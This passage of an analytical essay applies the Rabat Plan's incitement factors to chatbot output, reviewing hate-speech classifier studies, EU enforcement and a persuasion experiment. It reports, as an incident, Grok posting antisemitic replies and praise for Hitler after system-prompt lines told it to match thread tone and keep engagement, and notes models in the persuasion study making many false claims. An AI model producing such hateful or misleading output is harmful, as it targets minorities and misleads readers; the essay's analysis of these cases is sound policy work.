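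Contested policy claims are harder to classify because Article 20(2) also covers incitement to discrimination. An argument for issuing fewer visas is ordinary politics, while a demand that shopkeepers stop serving a minority is a call to discriminate. An argument for banning religious dress in schools falls between the two, since supporters may consider the ban neutral and opponents may consider it an attack on one faith. ARTICLE 19 argues that a country should not criminalize incitement to discrimination if discrimination itself is not a crime there. This would keep criminal courts out of many policy disputes, but a provider would still have to decide what its model will write.

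It helps to ask whether the proposal would take away rights that other people keep, and whether the text asks readers to act themselves or to support a change in the law. A boycott of a minority's shops can start the next morning, while a bill must get through parliament and perhaps a court. But some laws have done far more damage than any boycott, so a text urging parliament to strip a minority of citizenship should not be judged acceptable just because it is addressed to parliament. The Rabat experts also mentioned the cruelty of a statement and the harm it advocates as possible signs of severity, and both would count against such a text.

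### Criticism of a religion

The Plan allows attacks on religious ideas. It quotes General Comment 34, in which the Human Rights Committee rejected the use of blasphemy laws "to prevent or punish criticism of religious leaders or commentary on religious doctrine". Because Article 20(2) protects believers, not their beliefs, a model can write a harsh essay against the doctrine of hell or a satire about a church hierarchy without coming close to the speech the article prohibits. The Committee also objected to laws that favour one religion over another or believers over non-believers. A provider following this principle would check whether its model treats similar requests about different religions alike.

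A text can shift its target from a doctrine to the people who believe it within one argument. It might begin with a disputed verse and conclude that nobody who accepts the verse can be trusted as a neighbour. The verse is then a pretext for attacking people. Zufall and colleagues give the example of a post that demanded no mercy for terrorists and declared war on Islam. The post names a religion, but they treat Muslims as its target. A reviewer should therefore consider who would suffer if readers acted on the text, as well as whom or what it names.

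### Using hateful words and reporting them

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who shouts a slur at a neighbour uses it, while a dictionary that explains the slur mentions it. This distinction also applies to whole texts and explains why human rights law does not treat a person who reports hatred as its advocate. The Plan says the media should report "in context and in a factual and sensitive manner" while making the public aware of discrimination. ARTICLE 19 adds that speech may not count as incitement if a court can identify another reason for it, such as news, historical research or exposing government wrongdoing.

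A quotation or a work of history shows that it is reporting hateful words rather than endorsing them by naming the source, giving a date and commenting on the words. Quotation marks are not enough, because a writer can quote an old sermon against a minority with full approval. A model asked about wartime propaganda can name the author, quote only what the point requires and explain what happened afterwards. It also needs a real source, because if it makes up a quotation and attributes it to a known propagandist, it has written new propaganda.

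Fiction often has a weaker frame, because a villain's speech may run for a page without any comment from the narrator. The reviewer should consider how the speech would read if someone copied it without the rest of the story. A speech that names a real minority and a real town could be printed and distributed without changes.

The content of a translation barely helps to distinguish good uses from bad ones. A court interpreter or an asylum lawyer needs an accurate version of a hateful leaflet, because a softened one could mislead a judge. Somebody who wants to spread the leaflet among speakers of another language needs the same accurate version. The decision whether to translate it therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the user's apparent purpose. The model can also add notes explaining slurs and allusions, which would be useful to a lawyer but would have to be deleted before the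 translation could serve as propaganda.

Training data for moderators are harder still, because moderators and filters have to learn from examples that look like posts as they appear online, without a frame. Zufall and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted German prosecutors to judge examples. The prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into every punishable post, so nine volunteers made up 157 short texts, which the researchers found nearly indistinguishable in form from real posts. The texts were not punishable because nobody had published them openly. The researchers later released them as research data, and the dataset provides the frame that the individual texts lack.

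Only 13.5% of these made-up texts met the researchers' criteria for a punishable post, although the volunteers were told to write what they presumed to be incitement to hatred. Everyday ideas of incitement are apparently much broader than the legal definition. A deployer who generates a thousand such examples with a model may well have the same problem, and should have a lawyer check the labels before training a filter on them.

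### The EU offence as a decision tree

Zufall and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people without legal training, and then software, could apply a law against incitement. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. The researchers turned this into a series of yes-or-no questions. Annotators decided whether a post referred to a group or to a person as one of its members, whether the group fell under a listed ground, and whether the post incited hatred or violence. A post counted as punishable if it targeted a protected group and incited either. The questions left out the speaker's standing and the likelihood of harm, so they cover much less than the Rabat threshold test.

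In a first trial with the made-up posts, prosecutors agreed closely with each other, while laypeople who had only the text of the German statute agreed poorly. The decision tree improved the laypeople's consistency. The researchers then built a set of about 1,000 German posts. Besides the made-up texts, it contained posts from court cases, news sites and an anti-hate initiative, and 675 tweets from an existing collection. Two laypeople labelled the set, and a lawyer labelled 101 of the posts. These are their levels of agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa:

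| Question | The two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a target group? | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Does the post incite violence? | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Does the post incite hatred? | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Is the post punishable? | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The researchers' claim that laypeople can annotate consistently is too strong for the last two rows. Calls to violence were fairly easy to recognise, but incitement to hatred was not. The values for hatred are also unstable, because only 14 posts in the whole set received that label, and the lawyer's sample may have included just one or two of them. A provider that wants reviewers to apply the Rabat definition can expect most disputes to be about texts that stir up hostility without calling for violence.

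Only about 40 posts were punishable in the end. Of the 425 tweets that the earlier collection had classed as abusive or insulting, 0.9% were punishable. The final labels marked 120 posts as inciting violence, so at least 80 calls to violence fell outside the offence, for example because they targeted left-wing people. A provider would have good reason to refuse to write those too, but should not call them incitement under Article 20(2).

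Zufall and colleagues also trained a classifier on the data, using BERT, an early type of language model. When it predicted punishability directly, it caught only 28% of the punishable posts, and its F1 score was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate classifiers for the group and the conduct, combined through the decision tree, caught 43% and scored 0.42, but most of the posts they flagged were not punishable. With so few positive examples, the difference between the two scores may be due to chance. A stronger reason to prefer the tree is that a person can see which question led to the result and contest it. The researchers still advised against using any such system for legal decisions without human supervision.

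The mistakes corresponded to elements of the offence. The direct classifier wrongly flagged a post that repeated a demand for deportation without naming any group, and another that called for violence against gay men, whom the EU decision does not cover. It missed a chant about building a metro from Jerusalem to Auschwitz, because the chant does not explicitly mention Jews or killing.

### Definitions in a prompt

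With newer language models, a provider can write the definition of incitement into the prompt instead of training a special classifier. This works only if the model applies the definition it receives. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions of hate speech from laws, platform rules, Wikipedia, dictionaries and research papers. They had three small open models, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3-mini, classify 500 posts from the social network Gab, half of them hateful. They gave each model a definition from the dataset, a more detailed one from the Macedonian Wikipedia and a general one from the Merriam-Webster dictionary.

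Llama 3 scored highest with the detailed definition, with an F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.67 and 0.70 for the other two. Mistral did worst with the detailed definition (0.53), and Phi-3-mini's score barely changed. Switching definitions changed only about 50 of Llama 3's 500 answers. Korre and colleagues conclude that models rely more on what they learned in training than on the definition in the prompt.

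Their main experiment only partly supports this conclusion. The correct labels stayed the same whichever definition the prompt contained, so a model that faithfully followed a narrow definition would have lost points. The definitions also overlap, and many posts would probably count as hateful under all three. A second comparison, on a dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets, is more troubling because Llama 3 scored 0.74 with a definition from Syrian law that mentions only race, but 0.32 with the much broader definition from the dataset's own paper. The score should have been higher with the definition closest to the one the annotators used.

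One reported error also shows that labels can be questionable. Given the Wikipedia definition, which covers political views, Llama 3 did not flag a post that likened communism to an infection, although the dataset labels the post as hateful. The model's answer was arguably right, because the post attacks an ideology and the Plan distinguishes between beliefs and the people who hold them. These were small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still gives providers a reason to test whether changing the written rule changes the model's decisions as intended.

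### One day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested classifiers on a sample much closer to ordinary speech. They drew 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where English was the main language on Twitter. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. The labels followed Twitter's policy at the time, which covered direct attacks on protected groups whether or not the attack incited anyone, so the study is about hate speech in general rather than incitement.

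Agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure for more than two annotators. One analysis covered 423 tweets that at least one annotator had called hateful, and all three had called only 103 of them hateful. Violence was easier to judge, as in the German project. Two annotators who separated explicit threats and calls for physical harm from other hateful tweets reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.65.

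No classifier combined high precision (the share of its flags that are correct) with high recall (the share of hateful tweets it catches). The researchers also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a written definition and asked it for a yes-or-no answer on each tweet. It achieved high recall only with very low precision, flagging many tweets that were not hateful.

Some of these false alarms may come from the prompt. The annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence, while GPT-5.1's prompt also covered "subtle or implicit negativity toward a group" and additional grounds such as caste and age. A model that followed this wording would flag more tweets than the annotators did, even if it interpreted every tweet correctly.

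Precision is also low because hate speech is rare. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 290 in 100,000. A filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would produce about 260 correct flags and almost 1,000 wrong ones. If a tenth of the texts were hateful, about nine in ten of the same filter's flags would be correct. A chatbot provider can therefore expect better precision from a filter that checks only requests for leaflets about minorities than from one that checks every conversation.

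Tonneau and colleagues examined the errors of the specialised classifiers but not those of GPT-5.1. Of the 0.5% of tweets these classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were merely offensive, meaning they contained abuse but did not target a protected group. Most of the other mistakes were tweets that quoted or mentioned hatred, or that depended on context or spelling. The classifiers therefore had trouble distinguishing insults from group hatred, and mentions of hatred from expressions of it.

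The researchers attribute part of the difficulty to real ambiguity, but ambiguity can't explain all of it. Annotators agreed most on Turkish tweets (0.65) and least on Spanish ones (0.36), yet the best specialised classifier did far worse on Turkish than on Spanish. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs and has a maximum of 1, was 0.02 for Turkish and 0.28 for Spanish.

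Explicit phrases were also an unreliable sign of violent hate speech. The team searched all 375 million tweets from that day for nine phrases calling for the death of Jews, Muslims or black people. They found 90 matches and, after reading each one, judged only five to be real cases. They do not explain the other 85, which could plausibly include quotations and condemnations. A chatbot that refused every request containing such a phrase could turn away many people who wanted to report or discuss a threat.

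The specialised classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at labelling each one as hateful or not. About half of the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% with the highest scores, so human reviewers could find many of them by reading only that group. A provider could use similar scores to choose which logged conversations its staff should read, but users would already have the generated texts by then.

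## Extent when the first audience is one person

A chatbot's text usually has only one reader at first, the person who asked for it. Extent, the fifth Rabat factor, concerns how widely speech spreads, so most chatbot output initially ranks low on it. Whether the text spreads further depends on the user and the deployer, and some services publish a model's text immediately.

### What counts as extent

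In the text OHCHR published, extent covers the medium, the frequency, the audience's size and means to act, and whether the speech circulated in a restricted setting or was open to everyone. These elements can conflict. Thirty armed men listening to a speech can do more harm than a million people who scroll past a post and have no means to act on it. The Plan has no rule for weighing one element against another.

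ARTICLE 19 is stricter about publicity. In its version of the test, speech is incitement only if it addresses the general public or a number of people in a public space, and a court should at least treat a private setting as a mitigating circumstance. The organisation considers the internet a public space in many circumstances but admits that "private" sites complicate matters. It cites *Jones v. Toben*, in which the Australian Federal Court treated putting material online without password protection as a "public act". The Council of Europe's *Intermediate*, a guide to analysing the reach of hate speech, says private expression is protected by the right to privacy and does not aim at harmful results. The claim about harmful results is too generous, since people can plan an attack in private.

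Extent is hard to judge for a chatbot because anyone may be able to open the service, but each answer appears on one person's screen. The Australian court considered who could gain access. ARTICLE 19 asks whom the words address, which suits an ordinary chat better.

### The argument for limits at publication

Newspapers and social media deliver content to people who never requested it, while a chatbot generally gives hateful text only to people who look for it. For this reason, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) considered both the extent of dissemination and the likelihood of harm "more remote" with chatbots than on social media, and thought the Rabat factors supported narrower restrictions for chatbots. They concluded that if limits on hate speech are needed, most should apply to the systems that enable publication, not to the answers a model gives its users.

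The necessity condition supports this conclusion, because a restriction should be the least intrusive measure that works. Removing a hateful post from a platform affects someone who chose to publish it, while a model's refusal to write the post also affects people who wanted to study it, argue with it or put it in a play. Platforms also have better information than the model, since they can see the account, the audience and the date. Calvet-Bademunt argued in *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (Index on Censorship, 2025) that heavy restrictions on answers only he will read still reduce the range of views he can find.

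The claim about likelihood is weaker than the claim about extent. People who go looking for hateful text may be more willing to act on it than people who come across it by accident, so a smaller audience could be more dangerous. The study's summary includes only the claim about extent.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama explicitly assume that alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, succeeds well enough that only users who request a type of content receive it. Their argument also depends on the requester being the only recipient. Both assumptions were reasonable for the free chatbot websites they examined in January 2024, but either can fail while the other holds.

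### Private chats and texts that users post

The argument is strongest for a private chat. Somebody who asks for a bigoted monologue, reads it and closes the window has created something with about the same extent as a diary entry. But even an audience of one may have the means to act. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, told Index on Censorship that such exchanges take place in people's bedrooms, where nobody else can disagree with what the chatbot writes. Opponents of a hateful speech in a town square at least have a chance to reply.

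Hall was discussing AI companions, chatbots that keep up a relationship with a user over time. A lonely teenager might read the same accusation against a minority every evening for months, so the frequency would be high even though the audience is one person. This is a good reason not to treat every private chat as harmless, but a much weaker reason to refuse a single request from an adult. Hall said that radicalisation depends on the user's prompts as well as the model's safeguards.

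If the user publishes the text, its extent depends on how widely the user spreads it. The council candidate who prints 2,000 leaflets reaches up to 2,000 households, whether he or a chatbot wrote them. The model mainly makes it easier to produce text in quantity, because the candidate can get a different version for every street within minutes.

Limits at publication only work if someone is there to apply them. A leaflet has no moderator, and the company that runs an encrypted group chat usually can't read the messages. Public platforms have moderators, but they are not always effective. In October 2026 the British media regulator Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X removed illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Refusals by AI models are not reliable either, because a user can try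 another model or write the text alone.

The chatbots of early 2024 mostly refused requests for Facebook posts, which was an odd choice because Facebook has rules, moderators and a report button. A provider that wants to refuse texts nobody will check later has more reason to refuse a leaflet for a named street.

### Pipelines without an editor

Suppose a local news site automatically sends each day's police reports to a model and publishes the summaries. A badly written instruction makes the model mention suspects' religion and blame their whole community. No reader asked for this text and no editor read it before publication, so both assumptions behind the 2024 argument fail. The extent is the site's readership, as it would be for a journalist's article.

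The site's owner can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Air Canada tried a similar defence after refusing to pay a discount its chatbot had promised a passenger. As Index on Censorship recounts, the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a 2024 ruling held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The case was a consumer dispute and settles nothing about criminal incitement, but it supports treating a deployer that publishes automatically as a publisher.

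Here, a limit at publication would mean that the deployer has an editor, or at least a filter, check each summary before it goes online. Restricting publication would then be nearly the same as restricting the model's output.

### Grok's replies in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly in a thread on Musk's social network X when a user mentions the account @grok. On 8 July 2025 the account posted antisemitic replies and praise for Adolf Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the public replies stopped that evening and that xAI apologised at the end of the week.

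xAI blamed a code change that it had made the night before and that stayed live for 16 hours. The change brought old instructions back into use. The company said it had tested which of them mattered, partly through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one component at a time and see what changes. It identified three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce the leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

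This mechanism is plausible. None of the lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but a model that matches the tone of a hateful thread will produce hateful text. The explanation also suits xAI, because it attributes the posts largely to leftover code and users' own words. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek also considers Grok's training a likely contributor. Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget reported that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

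Those unprompted replies contradict the assumption that only people who request such content receive it. The prompted replies are a more lasting problem for the 2024 argument, because even a model that followed every request perfectly would show hateful text to people who didn't request it. When a troll asks Grok to praise Hitler and it does, everyone else in the thread gets the reply too, including Jewish users who asked for nothing. Grok's reply can also become part of the thread that its next reply is supposed to match.

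The extent was considerable on most of the Rabat elements because the posts were public, online and open to a general audience. In its explanation, xAI said how long the fault lasted but not how many posts or readers there were, so a court would have to get those figures from X.

### What the authorities did

Governments reacted within days, though partly to other posts. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content over insults to President Erdogan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, according to Malay Mail (2025). The block has little to do with Article 20(2) and is closer to the misuse of speech laws that worried the Rabat experts. Poland was angry about Grok's comments on its politicians, but its complaint also covered antisemitism. On 9 July its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate under the Digital Services Act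 (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*.

The Commission called xAI's representatives to a technical meeting the following week. In September it sent X written questions about Grok, including some on the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. Two months later it contacted X again about hate speech from Grok. A Commission spokesperson called the output "appalling" and said that X was obliged to act on the risks, according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, not hate speech.

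In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into how X had introduced Grok's functions on its platform. By then the most urgent concern was sexual images. Grok had created and published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, according to figures in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Such images raise different legal questions from hateful text, but the number shows how much a model can publish when its answers go straight to a public feed.

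The European Commission is investigating decisions that X made before any particular image or post appeared. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X must assess and reduce the risks of deploying Grok, including the spread of illegal content. X must also send the Commission a special assessment before introducing any new function that has a critical impact on the platform's risks. This approach suits the July fault better than a criminal case because the Commission doesn't have to prove intent for each reply.

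The investigation has been slow, however, and was still open in early December 2026, almost 17 months after the antisemitic posts. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's own service or a related system.

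### One output or many

When a person hands out 5,000 copies of a leaflet, a court can treat this as one speech act and count the copies. A model may write 5,000 slightly different paragraphs making the same accusation, each for a different user. If the court counts each text separately, each has one reader, and private chatbot answers could almost never score high on extent. Adding the texts together gives 5,000 readers, but by that method almost any popular chatbot would score high sooner or later.

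It is sensible to count the readers of separate texts together when the texts result from the same decision. Suppose a deployer tells a chatbot to attack a minority in every answer, and 20,000 customers each read the attack alone on their phones. A leaflet delivered to 20,000 homes is also read by people on their own, but nobody would call it private speech. In both cases one person decided to send the message, so the readers should be counted together.

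The case is different if 20,000 people each request hateful text for their own reasons. A library that lends the same racist book to that many readers hasn't addressed a crowd, so the extent of each user's speech should depend on what that user passes on. A flaw that makes the model produce hateful text is harder to classify because nobody chose the message, but the provider can correct it for everyone at once. The number of affected users helps in deciding how urgently to repair the model, but it can't establish the intent that advocacy requires.

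Measuring extent also requires deciding which texts to count together. Requiring identical wording would be too narrow, because a model rarely phrases a thing the same way twice, while counting all text about a minority would include school essays. Two German court orders concern particular claims. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court prohibited xAI from spreading through @grok the false claim that Campact, a political campaign group, received public money. The order, published by the court, refers to one reply to one X user. According to PPC Land, a Munich court held Google directly responsible in May 2026 for defamatory summaries in its search results and prohibited it from repeating specific false claims about two publishers.

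Both orders are preliminary injunctions about false statements of fact, so they apply to incitement only by analogy. A comparable unit for incitement would be the same call to action against the same group, however the model words it. "Don't buy from them" and "take your custom elsewhere until they leave" would count as the same call, but a history of boycotts would not.

The Hamburg case also shows why public answers are more likely to lead to complaints. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that Campact learned of the statement because the exchange was publicly accessible on X. If Grok had made the same claim to thousands of people in private, Campact might never have heard about it. Members of a minority may likewise never hear about hateful answers given in private chats, so a provider can't take a lack of complaints as evidence that its model rarely produces them.

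### What a provider can see and stop

Providers know much more about some arrangements than others:

| Arrangement | What the provider can usually see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat in its own app | The conversation, including the requested format and any stated purpose | The output, before the user receives it |
| Chat whose text the user posts | The conversation, but not the later post | The output, but nothing once the user has copied it |
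| A deployer's automated pipeline | The instructions, requests and volume, but often not where the text appears | Individual outputs or the deployer's access |
| Public answers on a platform with the same owner | The thread, the reply and potentially its audience | A reply before it appears, the whole account, or posts already online |

When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its provider doesn't see what the model writes or whether they publish it. Even with a hosted model, the provider could find out whether a user later published the text only by searching the web for the model's outputs. Edited text is hard to match, and tracking what users publish would seriously intrude on their privacy.

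A provider can ask deployers in advance whether a person reviews the text before publication. It can then apply stricter checks to those who publish automatically, and limit how much they may publish until it has seen how the service behaves. High volume also deserves a closer look, such as thousands of short posts about one minority generated overnight from a single system prompt, though these may turn out to be a training set for moderators.

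The July incident suggests that a company can treat public and private answers differently. Users could still talk to Grok privately while its X account was frozen, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. This supports the 2024 argument in one respect, because xAI could stop publication without closing the chatbot to everyone, but it did so only after the posts had appeared. A filter between the model and the public account could have held back some of the replies. A mistaken block there would have mattered less to a user, who could still ask the same question in private.

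Hall doubts that engineers should be liable for what a model writes, because the user's prompts heavily influence the text. That is a fair point when someone keeps prompting a private chatbot until it writes a slur. It is less convincing for Grok's public replies, which xAI traced to instructions it had put into its own system.

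## Likelihood and imminence of harm

A hateful reply from Grok can reach thousands of people without leading any of them to attack anyone. The sixth Rabat factor, likelihood, concerns whether people who read a text will act on it. For a chatbot's output, that usually depends on people who take no part in the conversation.

### How probable and how soon

Under OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), incitement can be a crime even if nobody acts on it, but a court must find a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action. If a preacher tells a crowd to burn down a shop and the police arrive first, the preacher may still be guilty. Toby Mendel, whom ARTICLE 19 quotes, explains that some likelihood is required because punishing statements that are unlikely to cause a harm does nothing to prevent it.

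The Camden definition of incitement, which the Plan cites, uses a different standard, an "imminent risk". Faith4Rights reproduces the definition and the factor on the same page without reconciling them. Probability is how likely an act is, and imminence is how soon it would happen. A speech with a 30% chance of causing an attack next year may meet the probability standard without creating an imminent risk, while one with a 1% chance of causing an attack tonight creates an imminent risk but hardly a reasonable probability. The factor's title includes the word "imminence", but the text below it doesn't mention time.

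The two standards also differ on what must be at risk. The Camden definition includes a risk of hostility, defined as an emotion, while the factor requires a probability of action. A text that makes readers detest their neighbours within the hour could meet the definition but not the factor if nobody is likely to act on that hatred.

A criminal court can avoid the conflict by requiring that harm be both probable and imminent, which fits the Plan's principle that limits on speech are exceptions. ARTICLE 19 takes this view. It sets no fixed time limit, but says the delay between the speech and the harm should not be so long that holding the speaker responsible would be unreasonable. A call for illegal action at an indefinite future time should not lead to criminal sanctions.

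For text written by a model, imminence can depend on whether it is judged from when the model wrote the text or from when a user posted it. Suppose a model writes a leaflet and a user posts it six months later, an hour before a march through a minority's neighbourhood. The risk is imminent when the user posts the leaflet, but it was not when the model wrote it. A model will therefore seldom have grounds to find imminence unless the request mentions an event such as the march.

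### "Bad tendency" in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has been inconsistent about how much risk a state must show. In *Conflicting Conceptions of Hate Speech in the ECtHR’s Case Law*, Sottiaux argues that the Court applies two incompatible tests to the same kinds of speech. Under the looser one, which Sottiaux calls the "bad tendency" test, a state may punish speech that might contribute to violence, discrimination or hatred at some indefinite time. The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in the early twentieth century to justify punishing left-wing and anti-war propaganda.

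In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), the leader of a far-right party had distributed leaflets with slogans such as "Belgians and Europeans first!" The court accepted his conviction because such language could arouse rejection or hatred of immigrants, particularly among less informed people. According to Sottiaux, the court did not consider how likely these effects were. In *Vejdeland v. Sweden* (2012), which concerned homophobic leaflets left in school lockers, the court acknowledged that the text did not encourage anyone to commit hateful acts, but still classed it as hate speech.

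Other judgments require a much clearer risk of harm. *Savva Terentyev v. Russia* (2018) concerned a blogger who wrote that people should ceremonially burn police officers in ovens in city squares. The court ruled that a state could punish such language only if it was likely to provoke imminent unlawful actions and exposed the police to a real risk of violence, and it found that the blogger's words met neither condition. In *Gül and Others v. Turkey* (2010), it protected demonstrators who had shouted violent slogans in support of an illegal armed group, because there was no "clear and imminent danger".

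Sottiaux contrasts the Russian case with *Lilliendahl v. Iceland* (2020), in which the court treated a comment calling homosexuality disgusting as hate speech. Both writers were unknown to the public, and neither text was likely to attract much attention. Sottiaux accepts that a sexual minority needs more protection than the police, but doubts that this explains the different outcomes, since the comment posed no real danger in a country as tolerant as Iceland.

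The main objection to the looser test is that governments can use it to silence opponents, since almost any harsh statement about a group might eventually have a bad effect. Françoise Tulkens, a former judge of the court, described the thinking behind *Féret* more sympathetically, saying that speech may create a climate in which once-impossible actions become possible. This account of how hatred spreads is plausible and resembles the Oversight Board's concern about gradual build-up. But a defendant can hardly disprove a claim about a climate, and a provider that reasoned the same way could refuse nearly any unflattering text about a minority.

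*Kilin v. Russia* (2021) concerned a man who had shared a video and a song that called for violence against Azerbaijanis and other non-Russians. The court saw no sign that the material was liable to produce imminent unlawful actions, but did not consider this decisive because the man clearly intended to incite. It cited a formula from the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, a Council of Europe body, which requires either a clear intention to incite or an imminent risk. The Rabat Plan requires both intent and likelihood. A chatbot's text that no person meant as incitement could therefore qualify under the Council of Europe formula if it created an imminent risk, but not under the Plan.

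Sottiaux wants the court to abandon the bad tendency test and recognise intentional intimidation as a separate category, which would cover harm that does not depend on persuading an audience. If someone has a chatbot write a threatening letter to a Roma family, the family suffers as soon as they read it, even if nobody else acts. Laws on threats suit that letter better than the likelihood factor does.

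### From an output to an act

When a user wants to incite other people, the model's text leads to harm only if the user publishes it, it reaches receptive people who have the means to act, and at least one of them acts because of it. ARTICLE 19 suggests questions that help a court assess the later steps, including whether the audience understood the speech as a call to act and whether the target group had recently suffered violence.

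The organisation also proposes asking whether an "ordinary, reasonable viewer" would understand that the speech was inciting them to hatred, a test it takes from an Australian case. This helps to interpret the words but is less useful for predicting harm, because the danger comes from the few people who welcome the incitement. An ordinary viewer may recognise a call to burn down a mosque and be appalled by it.

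A calculation with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. Suppose that users publish 5% of the hateful texts that a model writes for them. Of the published texts, 10% reach a receptive audience with the means to act, and one in 1,000 of those leads somebody to act. The probability that any one output leads to an act is

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000005,

or five in a million.

The same words become more likely to cause harm at each step. The probability is one in 10,000 once the user has published the text, and one in 1,000 once it has reached a receptive audience with the means to act. The Rabat Plan doesn't specify how high a reasonable probability is, but all three figures seem too low. In the Tigray case, the regional government had already published its post and armed people were reading it. Only the last step remained uncertain, and the war made it far more likely than one in 1,000.

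The calculation also depends on how the service works. The 5% figure applies when only the requester receives the text at first. If the model posts straight to a public feed, that figure rises to 100% and the risk per output is 20 times higher. If a chatbot persuades its user to attack someone, the user is the audience, so nobody has to publish anything.

### A rule for a million requests

If the model writes a million such texts, the expected number of acts is 0.000005 × 1,000,000 = 5. If the outputs also lead to acts independently of each other, the probability of at least one act is

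1 − (1 − 0.000005)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ 0.993.

Each text falls far short of meeting the likelihood factor, but one of them will almost certainly lead to harm. Unlike a judge, who decides whether one person deserves punishment for one statement, a provider has to decide in advance how its model will respond to everyone who makes a similar request, and it can foresee the combined result.

This is the best argument for letting the provider consider the total. Five murders are just as serious when they follow from a million different conversations. A refusal is also much milder than a conviction, so a smaller risk might justify it. Members of the Human Rights Committee made a related point in a concurring opinion that ARTICLE 19 quotes. They wrote that statements that fail the strict legal criteria may still form "part of a pattern of incitement", and that a narrow incitement law may not fully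 protect the people those statements target. That reasoning supports some restrictions beyond Article 20(2), but it does not make each statement in the pattern incitement.

The argument against using the total is that it is unfair to individual users. In *Shin v. Republic of Korea*, the Committee required a state to show the precise nature of the threat in a "specific and individualised fashion". A user who wants a bigoted speech for a play could fairly object that the provider is refusing because of what strangers might do. In the example, 950,000 of the million texts remain unpublished, so refusing them all would affect many people who never intended to show the text to anyone else.

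The total also grows with the number of requests. If an ordinary history lesson had a one-in-a-billion chance of inspiring an attack, ten billion such lessons would be expected to inspire ten. A provider that looked only at the total could justify refusing almost anything, which would be a numerical form of bad tendency reasoning. It would also have to judge the same paragraph more harshly than a smaller competitor would, just because it has more users.

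Refusing every request would prevent fewer than five acts, because some users would write the text themselves or go to another model. If four-fifths of the acts would have happened anyway, refusals would prevent one. The estimate of five is also very sensitive to its inputs. The true total would be 0.005 acts if each of the three probabilities were ten times too high, and 5,000 if each were ten times too low.

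The total is more useful for comparing different kinds of requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the million requests ask for a ready-to-print leaflet about a street where someone attacked a minority last week. If each has a 0.4% chance of leading to an act, they account for four of the five expected acts. Refusing them would affect 0.1% of requests and remove up to 80% of the expected harm. Even 0.4% may be too low for a criminal conviction, but it is about 4,000 times the average risk of the remaining requests. The provider will miss some dangerous cases, because users often don't say when or where they will use the text, but refusing only the leaflet requests is still better than refusing all million requests or none.

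### What experiments on persuasion measured

Researchers can study the last step of the chain by testing whether a model's text changes what people think and do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, compares leading language models with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. It analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supported the work, which also involved researchers at Oxford.

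In three of the four experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on UK policy. Participants rated their attitude to the position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically took 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

In the first two experiments, the models moved attitudes about 14 points further than the control conversations. The elite debaters' effect was 6 points smaller than the models', and coaching reduced this gap to about 4 points. The coached debaters matched only a model that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. The number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each type of persuader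 was. Accuracy mattered little, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

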